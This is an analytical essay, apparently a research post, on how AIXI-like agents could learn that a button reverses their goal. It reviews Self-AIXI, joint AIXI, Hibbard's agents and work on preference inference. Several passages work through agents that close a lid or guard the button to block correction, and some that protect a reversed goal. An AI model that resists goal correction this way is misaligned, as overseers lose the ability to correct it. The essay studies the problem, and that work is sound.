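The number of Grues falls after each press, and an agent that finds patterns as well as AIXI would surely notice. But it can already explain the fall by its own output of 0. Once it takes that output into account, knowing about the button press doesn't improve its predictions.

This answer depends on what the agent has tried. If it has never output a 0 with the button unpressed, every recorded rise in the count goes with a 1 and an unpressed button, and every fall goes with a 0 and a pressed one. The records then fit two rules equally well, one in which the output sets the direction of the count and one in which the button does. An agent that favoured the second rule would guard the button, though for the wrong reason. A single 0 with the button unpressed would refute that rule. The Grue agent ran such tests long ago, so in this case knowing the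 apparatus better makes it less careful with the button.

A program in which a press makes the apparatus destroy Grues whatever the agent does would pass those tests. But this override takes extra bits to describe, and the reversed agent's 0s never make up for them, because the ordinary rule predicts the same falls in the Grue count. Only an output of 1 after a press could distinguish the two, and the count would then rise and refute the override.

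Another objection is that the agent could model part of the world as a goal-seeker. It might conclude that something in the cabinet makes or destroys Grues depending on the state of a switch, and protect the switch without realising that the thing in the cabinet is itself. A reader of the post *AIXI and Existential Despair* expected an agent that is good at inference to include such an object in its world model. AIXI could learn in this way about a second robot in the room that made Grues and had its own button. It doesn't know that robot's outputs in advance, so a hypothesis gains weight by predicting them. But AIXI's hypotheses take its own outputs as given, so a hypothesis gains no weight by explaining those.

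If, however, the agent can watch the cabinet's circuits at work before its output appears, those observations are percepts, and a program that simulates the circuits gains weight by predicting them. The post argues that the agent would then be worse off. In its example, an agent is in an indestructible box with one input wire and one output wire, and it takes 10,000 bits to describe where those wires are and what passes over them. A program that runs the laws of physics and ignores the agent's outputs predicts everything correctly and is about 10,000 bits shorter than one that feeds the outputs to the output wire. Almost all the weight therefore goes to programs in which the agent controls nothing.

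Like the self-sufficient program for the Grue room, these have no effect on the agent's choices. Its choices then depend on whatever odd programs lie in between, such as one that gives a large reward for a particular string of nineteen digits. An agent that gave weight to such programs might output one such string after another.

Some replies to the post dispute this. One points out that AIXI's penalty for complexity doesn't apply to actions as it does to percepts, so much of the supposed saving disappears. Another argues that for every program that rewards a string of digits there is an equally simple one that punishes it, so the two cancel, though the post had already called complete cancellation "outlandishly unlikely". Even if the replies are right about the odd programs, they don't show that the agent would be careful. A program that computes the cabinet's outputs from physics correctly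 predicts 400 Grues after a press, but it also implies that nothing the agent does can prevent the press.

The derivation doesn't depend on the agent's goal, so it also applies to AIXI, which in Hutter's original design has a reward channel and, unlike the Grue agent, no goal about Grues. If somebody makes AIXI minimise reward, its records will still contain each action followed by the reward that such actions usually bring, and the likelihood ratio will again be 1.

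People can, however, train the agent through a reward channel, as Xia proposed for the anvil. In the Grue room, a human could lower the reward whenever a hand approached the button. *Can AIXI be trained to do anything a human can?* adds that the human could reward the agent for leaving a repair robot intact or building more of them. The post claims only that AIXI could come to behave as if it had learned about itself, and concedes that the human may need to be unfeasibly intelligent. One commenter notes that training the agent amounts to starting it with a different prior. Designers who know which beliefs they want would do better to build them in than to try to instill them through a long series of rewards.

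### Learning about the button through people

The agent can learn something about the button without training if people behave differently after a press. Suppose the engineers feel guilty about reversing its goal and usually deliver 50 extra Grues afterwards. A delivery is a percept that the agent's outputs don't explain. If deliveries follow nine presses in ten but only one ordinary step in ten, each delivery after a press favours a link by 9 to 1, and the agent soon becomes sure of it.

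What the agent learns may make it behave worse. It now forecasts 650 Grues after a press, 600 from its own work and 50 from the engineers, so it wants somebody to press the button, but the run ends with about 450. If the engineers confiscated Grues after each press instead, the agent would guard the button. Its attitude to the button depends on how the engineers respond and has no fixed connection with what the button does to the agent. The engineers also have to react to the button itself. If they react to the destruction of Grues, the agent's 0s explain their behaviour, and the button again makes no difference to the calculation.

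### Why designers leave the evidence out

The switch from 1s to 0s that would alert an outsider also appears in the agent's records, in the column of actions. AIXI's formula doesn't use that column as evidence about the world, for good reason.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A program learns by watching an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. Then the program has to choose without that knowledge, and it picks box 1 at random. If it treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it will reason that box 1 gets opened only when the prize is inside, and become certain of the prize even though the true probability is still 1/2. It would have become just as certain if it had picked box 2.

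Their remedy is to treat one's own action as an intervention, something the agent sets from outside, which they write *do(a)*. If *θ* is the unknown fact (here, where the prize is) and *o* is what the agent then observes, the two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

$$P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The second leaves out the middle factor, which is the evidence the action itself would supply. Ortega and colleagues write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, set the same factor to 1, reasoning that observations can surprise an agent but actions it chose itself cannot. An earlier paper, *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*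 (2009), compares the mistake of treating one's own actions as evidence to that of a statistician who simulates data from her model and then uses the data to update it.

This reasoning is sound for the boxes, because the position of the prize had no influence on the program's choice. In the Grue room, *θ* is what the button does, and the button influences the choice by changing the memory cell, which determines whether the choice is 1 or 0. This happens whether or not the agent knows about it, so leaving out the middle factor discards evidence. Ortega and colleagues stress that one has to know the causal structure before one can work out the effect of an intervention. An agent that doesn't know that a machine computes its choices has this part of the structure wrong.

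### An agent that also predicts its actions

Some designs include the missing factor. Catt and colleagues propose an agent with a second set of weights, over policies, which it updates on its own actions just as AIXI updates on percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study joint AIXI, which puts actions and percepts into one distribution, so a hypothesis gains weight if it made the agent's past actions likely.

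A made-up example, with numbers chosen only for illustration, shows how much difference this can make. The Grue agent now expects to follow its current goal 95% of the time. Somebody presses the button, the agent outputs 0 for several steps, and a second press restores its old goal. It then looks back at those 0s. If the button does nothing, each of them was a lapse with a probability of 0.05. If the button reverses its choices, each had a probability of 0.95. The percepts still favour neither hypothesis, so the whole effect comes from the actions:

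$$\frac{P(0\mid R)}{P(0\mid N)}=\frac{0.95}{0.05}=19$$

Suppose the agent began with odds of one to a million on *R*. Five acts of destruction multiply the odds by 19⁵, or about 2.5 million, to about 2.5 to 1 in favour. A sixth raises them to about 47 to 1, a probability of 98%. An agent that updates only on percepts would still have odds of one to a million after the same six steps.

The calculation treats the six lapses under *N* as independent, but a loose wire or a lasting software fault could also produce a run of 0s, and the agent would need other evidence to rule that out. The result also depends on how reliable the agent thinks it is. If it expected to follow its goal only 60% of the time, each 0 would favour *R* by 1.5 to 1, and it would need 35 of them before *R* became more likely than *N*. At 50% the ratio would be 1, and the agent would learn as little from its actions as AIXI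 does.

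## Agents that predict or recompute their own actions

An agent that counts its own 0s as evidence can become 98% sure that a press makes it destroy Grues, but that belief is useless unless the agent plans with it. AIXI assumes it will take the best action at every later step, so it would still forecast 600 Grues after a press. Several proposed designs let an agent learn about itself from its records, and they differ in what the agent counts as evidence and whether what it learns changes its forecast.

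### Recomputing past choices

Standard AIXI takes the actions in its history as given, even if it would not have chosen them. Suppose a technician holds a probe to one of the cabinet's circuit boards, and the cabinet outputs 0 although AIXI's decision rule picked 1. AIXI finds a 0 in its history and plans from there. It doesn't treat the mismatch as evidence about its environment, just as a person who takes over a video game from a clumsy friend doesn't treat the friend's bad moves as evidence about the game's rules.

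One proposed variant of AIXI disregards the recorded actions and works out what it would have chosen at each step. Here *π* is AIXI's decision rule, *e* stands for percepts, and *a*\* for recomputed actions:

$$a^*_t=\pi(a^*_1e_1\,a^*_2e_2\ldots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

The calculation starts with the action AIXI would choose before receiving any percepts. It uses that action and the first percept to compute the second action, and repeats this process up to the present. The variant then takes the action AIXI would choose after this reconstructed history. After *t* steps, the whole calculation takes roughly *t* times as long as AIXI's own.

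To notice tampering, the variant also has to see what its body did. In the Grue room, a light on the cabinet shows each output, so the next percept shows the action. If the light showed 0 at a step where the recomputed action is 1, something interfered between the choice and the output. People may be in a similar position, since they hear their own words and see their hands move but may keep no separate record of the decisions behind them.

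### The corrupted agent and the extended environment

The case for the variant rests on a theorem about action corruption. Let *f* be a rule that gives the probability that the body carries out action *a′* when the agent has selected *a*. Combining *f* with the decision rule gives the corrupted policy:

$$(f\circ\pi)(a'_t\mid a'_{<t}e_{<t})=\sum_{a_t} f(a'_t\mid a'_{<t}a_t,\,e_{<t})\;\pi(a_t\mid a'_{<t}e_{<t})$$

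If the decision rule picks 1 and the probe turns a 1 into a 0 nine times in ten, the corrupted policy outputs 0 with probability 0.9.

One can also leave the agent alone and put the corruption into its surroundings. If *μ* is the original environment, the extended environment *μ_f* takes the actions the agent selects, corrupts them by the same rule, and passes the results on to *μ*:

$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t}f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i}a_i,\,e_{<i})$$

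The double bar separates the percepts from the actions that the environment takes as inputs. In the extended Grue room, the cabinet works perfectly, but while the probe is in place, the apparatus treats a 1 as a 0 nine times out of ten.

According to the theorem, the corrupted variant in the original environment is exactly as likely to receive any given sequence of percepts as ordinary AIXI is in the extended environment. The two therefore earn the same expected reward:

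$$V_{\mu}^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{recomputing}}}=V_{\mu_f}^{\,\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}$$

The proof calculates the probability that the corrupted variant receives certain percepts by summing over everything its body might have done and everything it might have selected. Selections could normally depend on the body's earlier actions, but this variant ignores those actions, so the percepts alone determine its selections and only one term of the second sum remains. The result is the formula for the extended environment with the recomputed actions as inputs, and those are the actions AIXI would select there.

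The theorem doesn't guarantee that either agent does well, since AIXI may also make serious mistakes in the extended environment. But if the original environment and the corruption are both computable, the extended environment is among AIXI's hypotheses. Both agents can then learn about the corruption as they learn about any other feature of their surroundings. The proof also assumes that the decision rule never changes, which will matter for the button.

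### Training on harmless tampering

The proposal includes a training scheme. Before the engineers give the agent powerful tools, they show it a lot of the world and tamper with its hardware in ways that do no lasting damage.

Suppose the Grue agent uses the recomputing design and has seen the light match its recomputed action at several hundred steps. A technician now holds the probe to board 3 for a few steps at a time. Under one hypothesis, the probe has no effect, and the light differs from the agent's choice at 1% of steps because of random faults. Under the other, the probe makes them differ at 90% of steps. Each mismatch while the probe is on the board favours the second hypothesis by 90 to 1. Four mismatches in a row would move that hypothesis from a million to one against to about 66 to 1 in favour, whereas standard AIXI would learn nothing from those four steps.

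The technician then probes eleven other places, each with its own effect on the output. The agent could store twelve separate rules at, say, 20 bits each, or 240 bits in all. A single account of how current flows through the boards might take 150 bits and predict all twelve effects. Since each bit halves a hypothesis's starting weight, the single account would start with 2⁹⁰ times the weight of the list. It also covers cases the agent hasn't seen. No current flows through crushed boards, so an anvil would end the agent's influence on the apparatus, and the forecast for dropping one falls to 500 Grues. The programs that halt when an anvil hits could not gain weight from experience before the impact, but this hypothesis gains weight each time it correctly predicts the effect of a probe.

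The agent still doesn't believe that the cabinet computes its choices. It can avoid anvils using a model in which the choices come from outside and the cabinet passes them on, sometimes distorting them.

A hypothesis that uses the agent's choice in normal times and physics during tampering should predict better than the self-sufficient program, which works out the cabinet's output from its circuits alone. This is because AIXI's choices are very hard to predict from physics, while the agent knows the recomputed action with certainty. The agent should therefore not come to rely on the self-sufficient program, which would lead it to regard itself as a passive observer.

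This reply is weaker for the Grue agent, which nearly always outputs 1 and so is easy for a program to predict. The agent would sometimes have to act less predictably. If it output ten binary digits that a rival program could only guess, the rival's weight would fall by a factor of 1,024. A real computer's circuits are also easier to simulate than AIXI, which no program can reproduce.

Upgrades could also mislead an agent. A real agent can only approximate AIXI's choices, and with a faster processor it may recompute an old decision and find a better one. It could then mistake its old, slower thinking for corruption and conclude that more computing power prevents corruption. Nobody has proved that it would, because the approximations may not converge regularly.

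### When the button changes the recomputation

The proposal covers corrupted actions but doesn't discuss changed goals, so applying it to the button is an inference from the definitions, not a published result. Suppose somebody presses the button after step 9, the agent outputs 0 for the next twenty steps, and a second press then restores its original goal. When the agent recomputes its choices with that goal, it gets 1 for steps 10, 11 and 12, but the light showed 0 at those steps.

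Two kinds of corruption fit these steps. The press might have inverted each choice, or it might have forced a 0 whatever the agent chose. An agent that believed in inversion would have little reason to guard the button, because it would plan to choose 0s and get 1s. But the agent can also use the record to tell the two apart. If inversion looks more likely after step 12, the recomputed choice for step 13 is 0. Inversion would have turned that into a 1, but the light showed 0. Only forced 0s now fit, so the agent forecasts 400 Grues if somebody presses the button with 100 steps to go. This forecast is correct, and the agent reaches it by representing a future change of goal as future action corruption.

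The result depends on the agent having its original goal back when it recomputes its choices. The button changes the memory cell that holds +1, and the recomputation uses the same cell. Three steps after the first press, the agent has output nine 1s and three 0s, and it recomputes its choices with the reversed goal. It gets 0 for the early steps, where the light showed 1, and 0 for the last three, which matches what it did. It concludes that something was corrupting its actions until the press fixed the problem. Such an agent would guard the button against a second press and so protect the reversed goal.

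Storing each choice as it was made wouldn't help by itself, because the stored choices would match the light at every step and the agent would find no corruption. An agent that kept both stored and recomputed choices could do better. After the press, the two records would differ for the steps before the press and agree for the steps after it. That would suggest the press changed how the agent chooses, which is close to the third belief. But new information about the apparatus could also make an agent disagree with its old choices.

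### Freezing after an impossible action

*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar comparison for a different purpose. Its "extended environments" can run a copy of the agent and respond to what the agent would do in imaginary situations. In one game, a quarter of the rooms contain a button, and the agent gains 1 point for pushing it and loses 1 otherwise. In the other rooms, the agent's action has no effect. The game checks whether a copy of the agent would push a button if there were one, and the agent loses 1 point if the copy would and gains 1 if it wouldn't.

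Always pushing therefore averages −0.5 points a turn, and never pushing averages +0.5. Four standard learning algorithms averaged between −0.24 and −0.50. They did badly because the points in the empty rooms depend on what the agent would do, and the agent's experience there doesn't show this.

Their remedy is the "reality check". Before it acts, the modified agent checks that it would have taken every action in its history. If it would have, it acts as usual; otherwise it treats the history as impossible, assumes it is in a simulation, and repeats its first action forever. In tests on 25 environments, each also run with the rewards reversed, the change raised the average scores of all four standard algorithms. The largest gain was from 0.07 to 0.33 and the smallest from 0.61 to 0.64. The score of a much simpler agent fell from 0.76 to 0.71.

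Alexander and colleagues prove that the check never fails on a genuine history, but the proof assumes nobody tampers with the agent. If a probe forced a single 0, the Grue agent would find an impossible action in a genuine history and freeze. It would detect the tampering without learning anything about the probe.

### Learning one's own policy

Self-AIXI, the design by Catt and colleagues that keeps a second set of weights over its own policies, doesn't have to recompute anything. It averages the policies' predictions, weighted by how well each has predicted its actions so far. The result is a mixture policy, *ζ*, which predicts what the agent will do next. Self-AIXI then chooses

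$$a_t=\arg\max_{a}\;Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t},a)$$

*Q* is the reward the agent expects if it takes action *a* now and afterwards behaves as *ζ* predicts, with *ξ* as its model of the environment. Unlike AIXI, the agent maximises only over the next action.

This makes a large difference in the Grue room. Suppose the agent can also output 2, which closes a lid over the button but makes no Grue. There are 500 Grues, 100 steps remain, and somebody will press the button after the next step unless the lid is shut. AIXI forecasts 600 Grues if it outputs 1 and 599 if it closes the lid, so it outputs 1 and leaves the lid open. A Self-AIXI that is 98% sure that presses make it output 0s forecasts only about 406 Grues if it outputs 1, leaving aside its ordinary lapses, so it closes the lid.

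The agent can learn this only by experience, because only its past actions can change the weight of a policy. Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about the environment, so *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* classes it as a decoupled agent, one that has a model of itself but doesn't treat itself as part of the environment. If it studied the wiring diagram, its environment model could predict that a press turns +1 into −1, but it would still predict the same actions for itself. Somebody would have to press the button and later restore the goal before the agent learned to close the lid.

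Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's if two conditions hold. The first is a technical requirement on how the agent performs after actions it would not normally take, which they conjecture Self-AIXI meets. The second is that the class of policies Self-AIXI considers includes its own. They left open how to construct such a class, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* constructs one using reflective oracles, which let an agent appear in its own hypotheses. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two. The proof assumes that Self-AIXI's rule selects every action, so it doesn't cover an agent whose goal somebody has reversed for part of its life.

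### Learning one's own values

Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, has the agent learn to predict how well things will turn out, without predicting its actions. At each step *t*, the agent goes back over its history and computes how much utility followed each earlier step *i*:

$$ov_t(i)=\frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,u(h_j)}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}$$

Here *u* is the utility at each step, and *γ* is a number below 1 that gives less weight to later steps. The denominator makes short and long stretches comparable. The agent adds these values to its observations, finds the most probable program that predicts both, and takes the action for which that program predicts the highest value.

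Suppose the Grue agent assigns utility 1 to a step where the count rises and 0 to one where it falls, and *γ* is 0.9. A long run of rises then has a value of 10 and a long run of falls a value of 0. After a second press restores its goal, the agent looks back at the step just before the first press. The count rose at that step and then fell for twenty steps, so the value is about 1.1. The agent's action at that step was a 1, which usually comes with a value near 10, so the press can explain the low value, but the action can't.

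Hibbard's agent doesn't have AIXI's likelihood ratio of 1, because the value at one step includes the effects of later actions, and the program has to predict those effects. Like Self-AIXI, the agent doesn't assume that it will choose well in future. If it has also learned what the lid does, it will predict a high value for closing the lid and a low value for leaving it open.

Hibbard designed the agent mainly to evaluate upgrades. An agent can't work out what it would decide with more computing power than it has, but it can learn how value tends to rise with computing power, as one can estimate a chess program's rating from how many moves ahead it searches. The agent can also learn from upgrades to other agents, because a single program covers both agent and environment and shorter programs have an advantage.

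The design has the same weakness as the recomputing variant, because the agent computes past values with whatever utility function it has when it does the computation. While its goal is reversed, it assigns low values to the steps before the button press and high values to those after it, so it learns that pressing the button was good for it.

Hibbard also considers an agent whose utility comes from what people value. Part of its goal function is in people's heads, so the agent could raise its score by making people easier to please. He assigns a value of zero to past actions that changed people in this way. Whether this would prevent similar actions in future depends on how well the agent's model generalises, and he doubts that anyone could prove that it would.

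### Mistaking one's own choices for evidence

Self-AIXI's separate beliefs prevent it from learning about its actions from a wiring diagram. But they also protect it from self-delusion, which is what Ortega and colleagues call the mistake their program made with the two boxes. In a simulation, they had a program imitate an expert who knew which arm of a slot machine paid best. The program had to find this out by playing.

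They ran the agent three times for twenty rounds, treating its own choices as evidence. In one run it chose the same wrong arm 19 times and collected five rewards, and in another it mostly chose a different wrong arm. After picking an arm, it reasoned that an expert would have had a good reason to pick it. In three other runs, they treated its choices as interventions, and it tried more arms at first and later mostly chose the best one. These runs show how the error arises, but three short runs of each kind are too few to show how common it is.

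The Grue agent could make the same mistake about the button. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that somebody pressed the button overnight, and it decides by coin flip to test the apparatus with a 0. If its self-model gives a 0 a probability of 0.95 after a press and 0.05 otherwise, the agent will now think there is a 50% chance that somebody has reversed its goal, based only on a coin flip.

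The mistake is to leave out the reason for the action. If the agent's records include the coin and its self-model takes the coin into account, the 0 is equally likely with or without a press and the odds stay at 1 to 19. Ortega and colleagues make the same point about imitation, arguing that it requires knowing the reasons behind actions. They also note that no delusion arises if no hidden factor influences both actions and observations, and they think many practical tasks are close enough to this for the problem to be small.

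The recomputing variant accounts for the coin automatically, because it recomputes a 0 from the same coin, and that matches the light. It learns only from differences between what it would have chosen and what its body did. Ortega and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in the brain, where the motor system sends a copy of each command to the senses so that the brain doesn't mistake the body's own movements for outside events. Some researchers think this is why people can't tickle themselves.

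### One model for the agent and the world

An agent that put its actions and percepts into a single model could learn about its future choices from a wiring diagram. Joint AIXI uses the simplest such model, plain Solomonoff induction. It therefore fails in the same way as Solomonoff induction does in Kusum's example, where every even bit repeats the bit before it. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if actions are the odd bits and percepts are the even ones, joint AIXI can fail to learn that each percept repeats the last action.

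The light on the cabinet behaves in this way. For some sequences of outputs, joint AIXI's predictor assigns the whole series of correct light readings a probability that shrinks towards zero, while AIXI's own predictor always keeps that probability above some fixed positive value. With the normalised predictor, which assigns no probability to the sequence stopping, the agent eventually learns any deterministic environment, whatever the agent outputs. Wyeth and Hutter think this result is unlikely to extend to noisy environments.

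The failure is a worst case. The proof lets an adversary choose the outputs because joint AIXI's real choices are too complex for any of its hypotheses to represent, which makes them hard to analyze. Joint AIXI might never produce the sequences that mislead it. Nobody knows whether it would behave well in ordinary environments.

Wyeth and Hutter also define a mixture that predicts percepts at least as well as both predictors, up to a constant factor. But it weights hypotheses only by how well they predict percepts given the actions. In the Grue room, it would treat "the button does nothing" and "the button reverses my choices" exactly as AIXI does, so the agent's switch to 0s would again not be evidence for either hypothesis.

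*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops the joint approach further. Its hypotheses are "universes", each of which predicts both the agent's actions and its percepts. When the agent acts, the weight of a universe *λ* changes according to

$$w(\lambda\mid h_{<t}a_t)=w(\lambda\mid h_{<t})\;\frac{\lambda(a_t\mid h_{<t})}{\rho(a_t\mid h_{<t})}$$

where *ρ* is the average prediction of all the universes. The next percept changes the weights again in the same way. AIXI has no step that corresponds to this first one.

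In one such universe, the cabinet's circuits produce the agent's outputs, and the sign in the memory cell determines which output they produce. A wiring diagram and a sensor on the cell would raise the weight of that universe. Because that universe also predicts what the agent will do after a press, the agent could expect that a press would make it output 0s before anybody had touched the button. This is the first of these designs that can form all three beliefs about the cabinet from ordinary observations.

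The paper proves that if the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge to the truth. It also constructs hypothesis classes that contain every computable universe as well as universes with such agents in them. One construction uses reflective oracles, and the other uses a new predictor, the Reflective Universal Inductor, which can reason about programs that use that same predictor. The paper also shows that because the agent favours simple universes, and a universe is simpler to describe if the agents in it resemble each other, the agent initially expects, to some degree, that its own behaviour is informative about its surroundings, including other agents.

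Good predictions still don't guarantee a good plan. To find the best policy *π*, the agent in the paper evaluates

$$\rho^{\pi}(h_{1:t})=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\pi(a_i\mid h_{<i})\;\rho(e_i\mid h_{<i}a_i)$$

When the agent evaluates a policy, it assumes it will follow that policy at every step instead of using its prediction of its own actions. The Grue agent may be 98% sure that it would output 0s after a press, but it plans as though it could output 1s. Within the plan, it even treats those imagined 1s as evidence that the button does nothing. It therefore forecasts 600 Grues and leaves the lid open, as AIXI does. Joint AIXI, which also plans for the best action at every step, has the same problem.

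The definitions imply this result, although the paper doesn't discuss changes of goal. It describes planners that look only a limited number of steps ahead and learn a policy instead of working out a complete plan. If such a planner uses its self-model to predict its actions beyond that limit, as Self-AIXI does after a single step, its forecast for a press falls to about 400 Grues and it closes the lid.

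## Telling a changed goal from a changed belief or ability

An agent that closes the lid because 0s follow a press has learned how a press affects a machine's outputs, which is different from believing that a press changes the machine's goal. Suppose there is a second Grue machine in the next room, with its own cabinet and apparatus. An engineer opens the cabinet, alters something and closes it, and at the next step a Grue disappears. The engineer may have reversed the machine's goal, so that it now outputs 0 to reduce the number of Grues. He may have given it a false belief, so that it outputs 0 because it expects a 0 to make a Grue. Or he may have crossed two wires, so that it outputs 1 but the apparatus receives a 0. The loss of one Grue has probability 1 under all three explanations, so it doesn't favour any of them.

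The forecasts for these changes differ, though. If the machine has 500 Grues and 100 steps left, a reversed goal again leads to 400 Grues. Crossed wires lead to 598 if the machine compensates after a single loss, and a false belief leads to 580 if the machine needs ten steps to discover its mistake.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives a poker example of the same problem. Alice holds a hand that Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, based on his confidence, that she will lose. These aims are opposites, but each leads her to call when combined with the matching belief.

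### Why behaviour alone doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function *R*, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, bias and error. A pair is compatible with the observed policy *π* if *p*(*R*) = *π*.

Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy *π*, given a suitable planner, because one can always choose a planner that produces *π* whatever reward function it receives. A machine that destroys Grues could therefore want fewer Grues, more Grues or more teacups. Watching it in more situations doesn't show which, since the theorem holds even if an observer knows what it would do in every possible situation.

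The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest pair, as AIXI prefers short programs. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails, using the length of the shortest program as their measure. Given any compatible pair, a little extra code can compute the policy and wrap it in a planner that ignores its reward function. The result is an agent that wants nothing and merely happens to act this way, and no compatible pair can be much simpler. They also define the negative of a planner, −*p*, as the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite. The two reversals then cancel:

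$$(-p)(-R)=p(-(-R))=p(R)=\pi$$

One pair that fits the machine in the next room is "wants few Grues and picks the plan it ranks highest". Another is "wants many Grues and picks the plan it ranks lowest". The two descriptions are about equally long, so preferring the shorter one hardly helps to tell them apart. Later behaviour won't help either, because both pairs lead to the same actions. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that counting running time as well as length doesn't help.

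Part of their argument is weaker for machines than for people. They conjecture that any sensible account of a human's goals and biases must be much longer than the empty accounts, and they cite how much people disagree about what is rational as support. A sensible account of a Grue machine might be very short, but the mirror image is still a problem. The result also assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest to write.

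The mirror image may not matter for forecasting, because *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that two theories with identical predictions are equally useful for this. Both accounts of the machine in the next room imply 400 Grues, but they predict different results when somebody changes its internals. If the machine wants Grues but its planner picks the worst plan, repairing the planner will make it start making Grues, whereas if it wants few Grues, better planning will make it more destructive.

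Tampering can similarly be described as changing a goal or as overriding it. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a person whose behaviour was altered by drugs or brain surgery. One could say that the person still acts rationally but has a "twisted" reward function, which matches the old aims in the normal state and the imposed ones in the altered state, or that the reward function is unchanged and the person can no longer act on it. Pressing the button on the Grue agent loses 200 Grues when judged by the original goal, but nothing when judged by a twisted goal that favours Grues before a press and opposes them afterwards.

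### Assumptions that narrow it down

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what agents probably want or how well they plan, and that observation can't supply these assumptions. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree about each other's motives.

The simplest assumption is that the machine picks whatever it ranks highest, which rules out the mirror image. A weaker assumption allows random mistakes, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that it leads to wrong conclusions about agents with systematic biases. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) allows for every level of competence. It takes the most random policy for each attainable level of expected utility, then measures how well the best match among these policies predicts the machine's behaviour. A machine that makes a Grue at 80% of steps would match a policy that outputs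 1 with probability 0.8. Taken literally, though, the definition includes the lowest attainable level, so a machine that always destroys Grues would score as high with respect to the number of Grues as one that always makes them. One would still have to assume which direction counts as success.

An observer can also read the program. If Alice's program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she seems to want money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she seems to want Bob. Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. The same caveat applies to the Grue machine, where a memory cell labelled "goal" might control the fan.

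Changing an agent's surroundings can help distinguish a changed goal from a changed belief or ability without opening up its brain. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, trained two agents to collect a reward pill at one end of a T-shaped maze. Agent A trained only in mazes where the floor type, grass or sand, showed which end held the pill, while agent B trained on all combinations of floor type and pill location. In mazes where floor and pill still matched, both went to the pill at least 98.7% of the time. When the experimenters placed the pill independently of the floor, B still found it 99.6% of the time, but A did so only about half the time. Changing only the floor almost completely determined which end A chose.

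The experiment shows what A responds to, but not whether A has the wrong goal or the wrong belief. A might be heading for the end that goes with the floor, or it might want the pill and expect to find it there. Telling these apart would require another experiment in which A could discover its mistake.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent through experiments of this kind. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider. A firm that learned its customers cared more about price would probably change its prices.

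The basic example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. If it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. These two chances swap if the cheese is instead on the left with probability 0.9. They also swap if the ice is so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side with probability 0.75. A mouse that knows about either change will choose left.

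An ordinary causal graph of this situation has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a "mechanism" variable for each of the choice, the position and the cheese, which determines how each depends on its causes. The result is a mechanised causal graph. The mechanism for the position is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism for the cheese is where it tends to lie, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. Changing how slippery the ice is or where the cheese tends to lie changes the decision rule, whereas in most physical systems changing one mechanism doesn't change the others.

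To find the arrows, an experimenter picks a possible cause *C* and a possible effect *E*, holds all the other variables, *Z*, fixed, and switches *C* between two values. There is an arrow from *C* to *E* if, for some settings,

$$P(E\mid do(C=c_1,\,Z=z))\neq P(E\mid do(C=c_2,\,Z=z))$$

When an experiment changes a mechanism, the change must last long enough for the agent to learn about it, or somebody must tell the agent. For example, making the floor slippery for a few hundred runs tests the mouse's decision rule, but picking the mouse up once after it has chosen does not.

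The experimenter must still separate what the agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. Suppose the agent's decision rule responds to the mechanism of some variable. The experimenter cuts that variable off from everything it affects and checks whether the decision rule still responds. He then restores the connection, cuts the decision off from everything it affects, and checks that the response stops. If both checks succeed, the arrow from the variable's mechanism to the decision rule is called "terminal". The mouse's position fails the first check, because a mouse whose position no longer affects its chance of cheese has no reason to care about the ice. The cheese passes both. A variable is a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism, and a decision if one enters it.

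In the Grue room, the first check can distinguish a machine that wants Grues from one that wants a high reading on the counter. The engineers disconnect the counter from the Grues and reverse the apparatus. If the machine can find out about the reversal by other means and still adapts to it, it wants the Grues themselves.

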